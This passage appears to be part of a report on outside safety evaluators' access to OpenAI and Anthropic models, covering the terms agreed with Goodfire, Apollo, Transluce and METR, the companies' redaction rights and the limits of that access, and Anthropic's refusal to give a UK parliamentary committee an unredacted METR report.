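Goodfire's agreement matters most for research on features, because it is the only one of the four whose stated purpose is to analyse model internals. It will let an outside company use its own interpretability tools on models whose weights OpenAI keeps private. But Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, and OpenAI considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

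The others have more explicit rights to explain what they could not do. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can report a refusal. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will list any access it requested but did not get. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

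None of this amounts to full inside access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This early case shows that an evaluator with private access could publish a conclusion inconvenient to the company. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had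 done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

Readers still have to take much of the evidence on trust. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions in METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, the company refused to provide the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter of 4 December that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.
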